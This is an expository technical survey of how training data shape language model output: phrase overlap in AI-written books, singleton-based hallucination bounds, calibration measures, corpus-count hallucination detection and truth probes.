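Phrase counts can also show how much of a generated text already exists elsewhere. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon. They ran each book's full text through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and put a book in the AI group if Pangram flagged more than 25% of it.

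They then looked for rare expressions in the best-selling books. These had to have at least five words, appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and be absent from infini-gram's index of 4.7 trillion tokens of web text. "The question circled his mind like a vulture" is one example. For each book, they calculated the share of words that belonged to at least one such expression, ignoring matches to the book itself.

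| Group of 200 books | Average share of words in rare expressions |
|---|---|
| Best sellers with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| Best sellers with no detected AI text | 37.2% |
| Winners and nominees for literary awards | 19.1% |

Among the 50 top-earning books in each group of best sellers, the gap was larger, at 45.0% to 37.7%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures overlap and can't establish that anyone copied a particular book. Their study supports a weaker conclusion than Chakrabarty's statement, quoted in Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), that an expression found in a few books and nowhere in the web index was, with some confidence, taken from books. Most of the overlap also appears in books with no detected AI text, perhaps because writers of popular romances and thrillers describe similar scenes in similar words. Genre affects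 the comparison with literary fiction for the same reason.

Some of the matching volumes may be AI-written, since AI can also produce rare expressions. The grouping also depends on the detector. Pangram's reported error rates are well under 1%, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detector accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced.

Nobody knows which models wrote these books, so Google Books and the web index can't be treated as a record of what the models trained on. To test whether overlap comes from training, researchers could have a fully open model write stories, search its training corpus for phrases from those stories, and compare the results with those of a control model that never trained on the matching books.

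### When no long match turns up

A model's output may borrow heavily from its training corpus even if a search finds no long matching passage. Replacing every tenth word of a copied page leaves 90% of the words unchanged, but no matching run is longer than nine words. A translation can follow its source sentence by sentence and share no phrases with it. Tools that match spans of text, such as OLMoTrace, miss both kinds of borrowing.

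According to Ai2, post-training largely stops models from repeating long passages word for word, but shorter phrases from pretraining sometimes still appear in their output. Ai2 gives the example of a prize-winning short story that readers suspected was machine-written. A search turned up the phrase "sour tang of fermenting", which echoes a line on a fan-fiction website. A single match this short could easily be a coincidence, but many such matches in one text would be less likely to be coincidental.

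The search may also have covered the wrong text. For example, a search of the current version of RedPajama would miss any passage from the deleted Books3 collection. An output with no match is weak evidence of what else the model could reproduce, because a different prompt, such as the opening lines of a book, might produce a passage that an ordinary request does not.

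## Why facts seen only once predict hallucination

Models rarely recall a singleton, a fact that appears only once in their training data. The number of singletons also indicates how much the data leave out. Researchers have used this number to derive a minimum rate of false statements for models that closely imitate their training text. The derivation relies on an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

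### What a sample leaves out

Suppose someone draws 20 pages at random from a huge archive, and each page gives the opening date of one lighthouse.

| Lighthouse | Pages in the sample |
|---|---|
| A | 7 |
| B | 5 |
| C | 4 |
| D, E, F and G | 1 each |

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next page will be about a lighthouse not yet in the sample. It is the share of sampled pages whose lighthouse appears exactly once, here 4/20, or 20%.

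We can see why this works by setting one page aside and treating it as the next draw. The other 19 pages already cover its subject if it is about lighthouse A, but not if it is about D. Repeating this for every page gives 20 trials, and in four of them the page set aside is about a lighthouse that no other page covers.

The estimate gives the missing lighthouses' combined share of the archive's pages, which statisticians call the missing mass. It can't show how many lighthouses are missing. There may be three fairly well-known ones or thousands of obscure ones. The method works however unevenly the archive covers its subjects, but a sample of 20 pages gives only a rough figure.

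For a training corpus, this share is the singleton rate. It is a share of statements, not of distinct facts. Four of the seven lighthouses (57%) appear once, but the singleton rate is 20%, so using the share of distinct facts instead would nearly triple the figure.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) used this estimate to show that a model trained only on true statements would still produce false ones. If a model trained on the 20 pages imitates the archive well, about 20% of the statements it generates without a prompt will be about lighthouses outside the sample, because about 20% of the archive's pages are. The model has no information about those lighthouses, and there are far more plausible false statements about them than true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

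Their bound makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − calibration error − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / N)

The table works through an example with 10,000 training statements and a failure probability (δ) of 0.05.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | Share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once | 0.20 |
| Calibration error | Distance between the model's probabilities and the frequencies of statements in the source, from 0 to 1 | 0.05 |
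| Sparsity term, 3e^(−s)/δ | Allowance for lucky guesses, where false statements outnumber true ones by at least e^s to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Sampling term, √(6 ln(6/δ) / N) | Allowance for error in the Good–Turing estimate, where N is the number of training statements | 0.054 |
| Hallucination rate | Share of the model's unprompted statements that are false | At least 0.10 |

For the sampling term, 6/0.05 is 120 and its natural logarithm is 4.79. Six times that, divided by 10,000, is 0.00287, and its square root is 0.054. The bound is therefore 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.054, or about 0.10. With a million statements and the same rates, the sampling term would be 0.005 and the bound about 0.145.

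Calibration here means that the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in the source, not how often its answers are right. Kalai and Vempala measure calibration error by grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities and averaging the true frequencies within each group. The error is half the sum of the differences between these averages and the model's probabilities. A model that gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated on them if together they make up 10% of the source, even if only three of them ever occur there. A calibrated model can therefore assign a lot of probability to falsehoods.

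The sparsity term is negligible for detailed statements, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. If s is 20, there are about 485 million false statements for each true one, and the term is about 0.0000001. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the term would be 0.16, which makes the bound in the example negative.

A model that only repeated its training statements would never hallucinate. But it would give no probability to the unseen statements that make up about a fifth of the source, so its calibration error would be about 0.20 and the lower bound on its hallucination rate would fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model whose hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher bound without further assumptions. That model would be useless, since it repeats training statements most of the time and otherwise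 picks unseen statements at random.

### Where real corpora break the assumptions

The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact. Almost any Wikipedia biography breaks this assumption, and Kalai and Vempala accept that several facts in one document might make real models hallucinate less.

It also assumes that the training text contains only true statements, which no large web corpus does. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the theory has no separate notion of truth, because a fact is anything the source can state. If many web pages give the wrong year for a lighthouse, that year counts as a fact.

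The facts must be arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training text helps a model work them out. This excludes arithmetic, but many facts are only partly arbitrary, such as the drug types and nationalities that Olmo 3 and the Hubble models could sometimes guess from names. Such clues also break the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala allow for some unevenness by multiplying the sparsity term by r, which limits how far any unseen statement's probability of being true can exceed the average. The bound remains useful with a large r if false statements outnumber true ones by hundreds of millions to one.

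Finally, each training statement must be an independent draw from the same source. The Pile's three copies of Wikipedia break this rule. No fact stated in them can be a singleton, even if it appears nowhere else. Conversely, removing duplicate copies of a page can turn its facts into singletons without changing what the corpus covers. In both cases, the singleton rate becomes a poor estimate of how much is missing.

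Even an accurate singleton rate would explain only some hallucinations. Book and paper titles tend to appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala expect few to be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a cause, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models give better references on the same topics.

### Prompts and the option of not answering

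*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Each training example is a prompt with a response. A prompt is a singleton if exactly one example gives it a response other than "I don't know". If 20% of the examples about birthdays have singleton prompts, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, provided each person comes up as often in the questions as in the training data.

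With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration error

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt. For birthdays it is 364, so 2/m is only 0.005. This version works where the earlier one failed, but it needs far more data. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term is 0.90 and the bound is uninformative. With 100 million, the term is 0.015, so a singleton rate of 0.20 and a calibration error of 0.05 give a minimum error rate of about 0.13.

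Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice its error rate when sorting correct answers from wrong ones, less some small corrections. The sorting test uses a mixture of half correct answers and half random wrong ones, and the model accepts every answer to which it assigns a probability above a threshold. If nothing in the training data distinguishes a person's real birthday from the other 364 dates, the model will sort badly and therefore generate errors too.

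This version uses a simpler calibration error, the difference between the share of training responses above the threshold and the share of the model's own responses above it. If the two shares differ, scaling the probabilities of the responses above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so ordinary pretraining tends to remove the difference.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect support. In tests of models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, base models' confidence in the meaning of their answers generally matched their accuracy, while instruction-tuned models were less reliably calibrated. The support is indirect because the tests measured the calibration of individual answers, which is not the quantity in the bound.

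Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The system is badly calibrated in the theory's sense, because it declines to answer questions that the source text does answer. Post-training that rewards a model for declining when it is unsure can likewise lower hallucination and raise calibration error.

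OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which both papers reproduce, show that the base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that reinforcement learning made it less so. This fits the theory, but losing calibration doesn't by itself reduce hallucination, since a model that guesses too confidently is also poorly calibrated.

According to Kalai and colleagues, benchmarks encourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

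### Changing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data with known singleton rates. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As the singleton rate increased, the share of false records the models generated rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

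They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. But with a fixed number of training examples, a lower singleton rate usually means fewer people to learn about and more repetition of each. The experiment therefore can't show whether the singletons themselves caused the errors.

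Another test kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately made calibration worse by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. In T5-small, hallucination fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

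The reduction may not benefit a user who asks about people whose facts the model reproduces less accurately. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in unprompted text, where a model can improve its score by generating more text about the people whose facts it reproduces best. They warn that repetition could bias models toward the repeated facts.

### Counting new statements instead

Das and Srivastava replace the singleton rate with the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model generates a statement absent from its training data. If the source has at most K facts and there are U unseen statements, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

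hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

If unseen statements outnumber facts by a million to one and δ is 0.05, the factor in parentheses is 0.99998, so almost everything new the model generates is false. This version doesn't require the model to be calibrated, and more training data doesn't weaken it. It still assumes that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true.

Das and Srivastava also derive a bound from the missing mass, but it is much weaker because it divides the missing mass by K + 1. With K = 10,000 facts and a missing mass of 0.20, the lower bound on the hallucination rate would be at most 0.00002, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Their work is useful in practice because of the innovation rate, which anyone with the training data can estimate by having the model generate statements and searching the data for them.

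They tried this with simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review, and the share they rejected closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about factual errors, because a judge could reject a text for being garbled and accept a fluent review of a made-up meal.

Infini-gram could check whether a generated sentence appears word for word in a large open corpus, but it would count every paraphrase as new. Das and Srivastava also tested a looser measure, which counts a statement as new only if a neural network finds no training statement with nearly the same meaning. Even this measure would count a correct deduction from two training pages as new.

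### New statements that are true

In science, statements absent from the training data can be valuable. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and divide them into a small frontier of plausible candidates and a much larger set of arbitrary falsehoods. If each frontier candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model generating those candidates will produce, on average, one discovery for each hallucination. A higher singleton rate should then allow more discoveries and more hallucinations.

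This was tested with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In materials science, a model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and the geometry of a crystal, and had to propose the exact formula. The training data came from a November 2024 database snapshot, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. In genomics, a model had to find a single edit to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

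In both fields, models trained on more singletons found more of the right answers. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b's success rate rose from 21.3% with no singletons to 27.8% when every training example was a singleton. Giving the model more time to reason raised its scores but did not remove the trend. Training on the same examples three or five times removed it, and calibration error then grew with the singleton rate, as the theory would suggest.

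For unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, hallucinations rose along with discoveries. For the newer materials, 98% to 99% of the model's output was already new to it, so that share could hardly rise. Instead, at a higher singleton rate, the model produced right formulas in place of some wrong ones.

A singleton in the materials experiment is a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appears once, not a fact that appears once. A training set full of singletons therefore covers more of chemistry. To rule out broader coverage as the explanation, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of combinations at 5,000 and the number of examples at 10,000, and discoveries still increased. But this control also changes how the examples are distributed. With no singletons, every combination has two examples. At a singleton rate of 40%, 4,000 combinations have one example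 and the other 1,000 have six each, so the well-covered combinations could explain some of the gain.

The discoveries were also modest, because the model had to recover formulas already on record, with the crystal's geometry as a clue. Even so, the results suggest that developers who remove rare material to reduce hallucination may also lose some useful new answers.

### Measuring a real corpus

No one appears to have published the singleton rate of a real pretraining corpus. The closest studies count facts from a list chosen in advance. Christoph and colleagues did this for Wikipedia, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) for Dolma in 12 languages. In languages with non-Latin scripts, most of the listed facts appeared very few times or not at all. Models still got some of these facts right, mainly by transferring knowledge between languages, so a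 count in one language can make a fact look rarer than it is.

The singleton rate depends on every statement of a given kind, including those about people and places that nobody thought to list, so an auditor can't calculate it from a list. Extracting all of those statements from a corpus the size of Dolma would be a huge job, but a sample is enough, because the singleton rate is the chance that a randomly chosen statement has no match elsewhere in the corpus. An auditor could have a language model read random documents until it has found 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, then search the whole corpus for other statements of each birthday. If 200 have no match, the rate is about 20%, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

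The auditor would need to search the whole corpus for each sampled fact, since a fact that appears once in a 1% sample may appear a hundred times in the rest. The search must also catch paraphrases and distinguish people with the same name. This hardly matters for famous people, because one other mention is enough to show that a fact isn't a singleton. The errors would fall mostly on facts stated two or three times, which can look like singletons if the search misses a paraphrase. The auditor should also report one rate that counts copied pages separately and another that merges them.

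To test the theory, the auditor would then ask a base model trained on that corpus for people's birthdays, choosing people in proportion to how often the corpus states their birthdays. The original calibration error is hard to calculate because it requires adding up the model's probabilities for every possible wording of each fact. The version by Kalai and colleagues is more practical if all the answers use one date format, since it needs only samples of the training answers and the model's answers.

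## Using corpus counts to judge confidence and detect hallucination

The singleton rate predicts how often a model will be wrong across many statements, but a user usually wants to know whether to trust one answer. The user can consider the model's own confidence and, with an open corpus, the number of times the names and phrases in the question and answer occur in the training text. How much these counts add depends on how reliable the model's confidence is for rare facts as well as common ones.

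### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The table works through an invented example with 400 answers in two bins.

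| Average confidence | All facts | Rare facts | Frequent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 of 200 right (48%) | 30 of 100 right (30%) | 66 of 100 right (66%) |
| 80% | 158 of 200 right (79%) | 20 of 50 right (40%) | 138 of 150 right (92%) |
| **ECE** | 0.015 | 0.267 | 0.136 |

For all facts, the gaps are 0.02 and 0.01 and the bins are the same size, so the ECE is 0.015, which is excellent. For rare facts, the ECE is (100 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.40) / 150, or 0.267. The model is far too confident about rare facts and not confident enough about frequent ones, and the two errors almost cancel when the answers are pooled. This can happen whenever accuracy varies more with fact frequency than confidence does.

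ECE ignores the direction of the error, so an auditor should also report average confidence minus accuracy for each group. In the example, that is 60% minus 33%, or 27 percentage points, for rare facts. Each group also needs many questions, because even a perfectly calibrated model will show an average gap of about 12 percentage points by chance in a bin of ten answers at 50% confidence.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used bins with equal numbers of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins. It also reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If a model is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence, its ECE is 0, but its Brier score is 0.25 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

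They tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on BEAR, the set of simple facts that Christoph and colleagues also used, and found most of them overconfident. Rewording the statements improved calibration. For the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the calibration error fell from 0.154 with one wording to 0.024 when they averaged confidence over five wordings and counted the confidence as zero for any wording that produced a different answer.

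### Confidence in popular wrong answers

According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, error rates rise as facts become less popular, but models' confidence does not fall in proportion. This is possibly because a model can be confident in a familiar name even when it is the wrong answer.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They had no access to the training data, so they measured an entity's popularity by its links across Wikipedia's language editions and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention two names together. About 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers named an entity more popular than the correct one, such as a better-known director.

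GPT-3.5 was also more confident in a wrong answer if Wikipedia often mentioned that answer alongside the subject of the question. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. It was only 0.04 for players' birthplaces, perhaps because few articles mention both the player and the city.

Ni and colleagues then used popularity to adjust the models' confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050. These gains probably overstate popularity's contribution, because rescaling confidence can reduce ECE without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. The original confidence scores may also have been inflated, because they averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If the three tokens of a name have probabilities of 0.2, 0.95 and 0.95, the average is 0.70, but the probability of the whole name is 0.18.

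*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on six versions of 12,210 multiple-choice questions. The versions differed in how popular the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. In the "popular trap" version, every wrong option was more popular than the right one.

On one set of trap questions, the right option was always the least popular of the four. When the models chose a highly popular option, they had about 52% confidence and were right less than 4% of the time. When they chose an unpopular option, they had 53% confidence and were right 46% of the time. The near-zero accuracy is mostly due to the design of the questions, so it is more telling that the models' confidence was almost the same in both cases.

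There is less evidence that popular options caused the errors. Average accuracy was 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options, 43.8% with popular ones and 43.3% with unpopular ones. But some stronger models did worse with the popular options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% with random wrong options to 58.7% with popular ones on the same set of questions.

Abdallah and colleagues also developed a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. It raised accuracy on the trap questions from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always choosing the least popular option would have scored 100%. On the version with random wrong options, which is a fairer test, the correction raised accuracy from 42.5% to 49.6%.

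A model can also state its confidence as a number, which it may base on how people write about confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the training data of OLMo models for documents resembling either the question and answer or the request for a confidence score, then estimated which kind had more influence on the stated number. Documents about the question had more influence in only about 44% of comparisons for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and in 59% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The study did not test these estimates by retraining the models, but they suggest that a stated confidence of 90% may partly reflect wording learned from documents unrelated to the question.

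### Counting the words in questions and answers

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested whether counts from a model's own corpus can identify wrong answers. They used the two RedPajama-INCITE models and built suffix arrays for 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, leaving out the books for copyright reasons.

For each question, they counted every run of one to five tokens, along with key phrases suggested by GPT-4o. For each answer, they counted single tokens, pairs and the whole answer. They turned these counts into two kinds of score. One is the average count. The other measures how predictable the text is from the corpus, by comparing the count of each run with the count of the same run without its last token.

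The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (an open version of Natural Questions), and CoQA (a reading test in which the model answers from a supplied passage). In the main tests, an answer counted as a hallucination if it didn't exactly match an accepted answer.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation.

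Counts from the question reached about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open and showed no measurable relation to accuracy on CoQA. The model's log-probability, the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens, did better than any count. On CoQA, answers that were common in the corpus were more often right, but this relation was much weaker when the scoring accepted partial matches.

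The relation between a generated answer's corpus frequency and its correctness was S-shaped. The most frequent answers were often wrong because many were stock phrases or fragments. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to be real names, and the more common ones were more often right. AUROC treats a higher score as always better, so it can fail to detect a relation that changes direction. A decision tree can use such a relation because it can set more than one cutoff.

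They therefore trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows the accuracy of a small decision tree for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Question set | Log-probability only | With average counts | With predictability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% ± 2.6 | 78.1% ± 2.6 | 77.2% ± 2.5 |
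| NQ-Open | 58.8% ± 7.6 | 72.7% ± 5.7 | 55.2% ± 14.1 |
| CoQA | 71.2% ± 1.2 | 72.8% ± 1.0 | 71.2% ± 0.8 |

Adding the average counts raised the tree's accuracy by one or two percentage points on TriviaQA and CoQA, and by 14 points on NQ-Open, where results varied widely between runs. A single log-probability cutoff scored 64.2% ± 12.6 on NQ-Open, better than the tree that used only log-probability, so the gain over the best simple method is closer to nine points. Under the looser scoring rule, average counts still raised the tree's accuracy on NQ-Open from 50.1% to 61.0%, so the improvement is probably not all noise.

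Some of the errors the counts detected had little to do with knowledge. The model sometimes wrote "Q:" instead of an answer, as if starting another question. These outputs all had the same predictability score, so a decision tree could isolate them. A simple check on the answer's format would also catch them without a corpus.

The weak result for questions is compatible with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises steeply with the number of documents mentioning both the subject and the answer. Zhang and colleagues counted matches for exact wording, and one common term can dominate an average of raw counts. In a question about the *Communist Manifesto*, "Manifesto" has about 1.6 million matches and "21, 1848" has fewer than 5,000. Exact wording is also a poor test of whether the corpus covers a topic, since 44% of the five-token runs in NQ-Open questions never appear in the indexed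 corpus.

### Searching for documents when counts are low

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses corpus counts to decide when a model should look something up. The system works in two stages to answer questions that require several facts.

1. **Check the question.** A small language model picks out the names in the question, and infini-gram counts them in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus of about 4 trillion tokens. If the average count is below 1,000, the system searches Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the prompt.
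2. **Check the draft.** After each sentence the model writes, the small model extracts its claims as a subject, a relation and an object. The system counts how often the subject and object appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. If any pair has a count of zero, it searches for the subject and relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

In one example, the model has to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare in the corpus, so the system searches first, and the model correctly names the director as Xawery Żuławski. The model then gives his mother as Anna Żuławski. The two names never appear together in the corpus, so the system searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model corrects the answer to Małgorzata Braunek. The search leaves out "Anna Żuławski" because including that name could bring up the wrong pages.

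Min and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA.

| Model | No search | Best rival method | QuCo-RAG | Whose corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | 20.1% | 25.3% | 32.7% | Its own |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 28.5% | 29.7% | 41.7% | Its own |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 33.3% | 37.4% | 46.8% | Its own |
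| Llama 3, 8B | 29.5% | 33.5% | 38.4% | Stand-in |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 26.4% | 35.9% | 50.0% | Stand-in |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 60.0% | 64.6% | Stand-in |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1% | 51.0% | 59.7% | Stand-in |

The last four models have undisclosed training data, so OLMo 2's corpus served as a stand-in. It works well enough for deciding when to search, probably because large web corpora overlap, but it can't show what those models were trained on. Even for OLMo 2, the counts cover only pretraining data, and the tested models had also been post-trained.

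Removing QuCo-RAG's check on the question lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 32.7% to 30.2%, and removing the check on the draft lowered it to 27.6%. The rival methods also used different search queries, so some of QuCo-RAG's advantage may come from better searches.

Min and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from each question set, and the second check caught 47% to 52% of the false sentences in them. In most of the sentences it missed, the two names appeared together in the corpus but in a different relation, such as a film and its producer when the question asked for the director.

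Also searching for the exact words of the claim raised detection to between 77% and 81%, but required 39% to 51% more searches. Many true statements would also fail this test because nobody had written them in those words, so a zero count is a better reason to check a statement than to call it false.

Min and colleagues' results by frequency are also relevant to whether models have lower confidence on rare facts. Two of the rival methods search when the model's confidence appears low. FLARE searches when the model gives a token low probability, and DRAGIN uses a combination of several internal signals. The table groups the published results for the 7-billion-parameter model into three frequency bands.

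| Average count of names in the question | Accuracy with no search | FLARE searches per question | DRAGIN searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 12.5% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 51–1,000 | 25.4% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Over 1,000 | 24.9% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The model was right half as often in the lowest band, yet neither method searched more often there. This suggests that the model's internal signals did little to indicate likely errors on rare names. The evidence is indirect, because the number of searches also depends on each method's settings and the length of the answers.

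### Right answers that a model doesn't give

A model can answer wrongly even when a fact is well documented and has a high corpus count. Ruscio and Thompson (*On the Tip of the Tongue*, 2026) looked for cases in which a model answers wrongly although the right answer can be decoded from its internal activity. They tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on 500 PopQA questions each, and later repeated the tests on five Qwen3 models.

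A model processes text in layers and chooses a token after the last layer. Ruscio and Thompson applied that final step to the middle layers to score the first token of the right answer. They called the answer readable if this token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other birthplaces.

By this test, the right answer was readable in 23% to 42% of the cases where the eight models failed to choose its first token. Some of these cases will be due to chance, since a random choice among nine tokens is right 11% of the time. A trained probe found readable answers in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. The methods often identified different answers as readable, so the result is better evidence that the right answer is sometimes readable when a model fails to choose it than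 that a model knew a particular fact.

Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final layer, raising the right answer's support to the level typical of the model's successes. This made the first token right in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer right in only 30% to 38%. The edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, and it worked at least as well when the answer had not been readable, so its success doesn't show that the model already knew the fact.

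A simple preference for common words explained little of the models' failures. In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average internal state favored the token it wrongly chose, and this preference was linked to token frequency. But removing the part of the final state associated with frequency corrected the first token in only 2% to 5% of failures. The frequencies came from WikiText-103, a sample of Wikipedia text, and measure how common individual tokens are, not how often the models trained on each fact.

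Prompt wording mattered more. For some facts, one prompt format produced the right answer and another did not. Copying the model's activity from the successful prompt into the failing one corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while copying activity from a different question corrected it in at most 12%.

### What counts add, and a missing experiment

The evidence for using counts is mixed partly because the studies measure frequency in different ways.

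| Study | Measure of frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Runs of tokens, key phrases and whole answers | The models' own corpus, without books |
| Min and colleagues | Names, and pairs of names | OLMo 2's own corpus, used as a stand-in for other models |
| Ni and colleagues | Links to an entity, and articles that mention two names | Wikidata and Wikipedia |
| Abdallah and colleagues | Page views | Wikipedia |
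| Ruscio and Thompson | Individual tokens | WikiText-103 |

Wikipedia page views are a reasonable substitute for corpus counts when the training data are closed, but they can miss names that are common in a corpus and rarely looked up. Abdallah and colleagues compared page views with the probability each of their models assigned to a name on its own. The average correlation was 0.70, so page views are better suited to broad comparisons than to judgments about a particular rare fact.

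Corpus counts add the most information when the model is confident but the corpus contains little or nothing to support its answer. The model's probability may then reflect a familiar name or a plausible pattern, and a low count is a warning that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. When both names in a claim are common, the count is weak evidence of whether the answer is right, and the model's log-probability is usually a better guide. Low counts would still be useful warnings if the model were calibrated, because even a calibrated base model must produce some falsehoods about rare facts.

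None of these studies plots calibration curves by exposure count for a fully open model. Min and colleagues report accuracy by frequency but not confidence, while Kissling and colleagues report confidence and accuracy without counts. A researcher could combine the two fairly easily by putting the BEAR questions to a model such as Olmicro and counting how often its training data mention each subject together with the right answer. The researcher would then group the questions by number of mentions, such as 0, 1–10, 11–100 and more than 100, and plot accuracy against confidence for each group.

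If the calibration curves for rare and common facts coincide, the model's confidence already reflects how rare a fact is. If the curve for rare facts is lower, an answer given with 80% confidence is less likely to be correct when the fact is rare. A user doesn't know the right answer, so a second test should count how often the subject appears in the corpus together with the answer the model gave. The researcher could then fit one predictor of correctness using confidence alone and another using both confidence and that count, and compare their Brier scores on new questions.

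## What activations and self-reports reveal about training exposure

A researcher with a model's weights can measure its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and look for signs that it knows a fact or that a statement is true. A researcher can also ask the model what it knows. With either method, apparent knowledge may only reflect exposure, because true statements and well-known names are common in training data.

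### Training and testing a probe

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes this list, h, and calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. As before, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, until p is close to 1 for one kind of text and close to 0 for another.

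*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical way to build a truth probe. The researchers run true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", through the model and record the activations at each statement's last token. They train the probe on 70% of the statements and test it on the remaining 30%. A harder test uses statements about a different subject.

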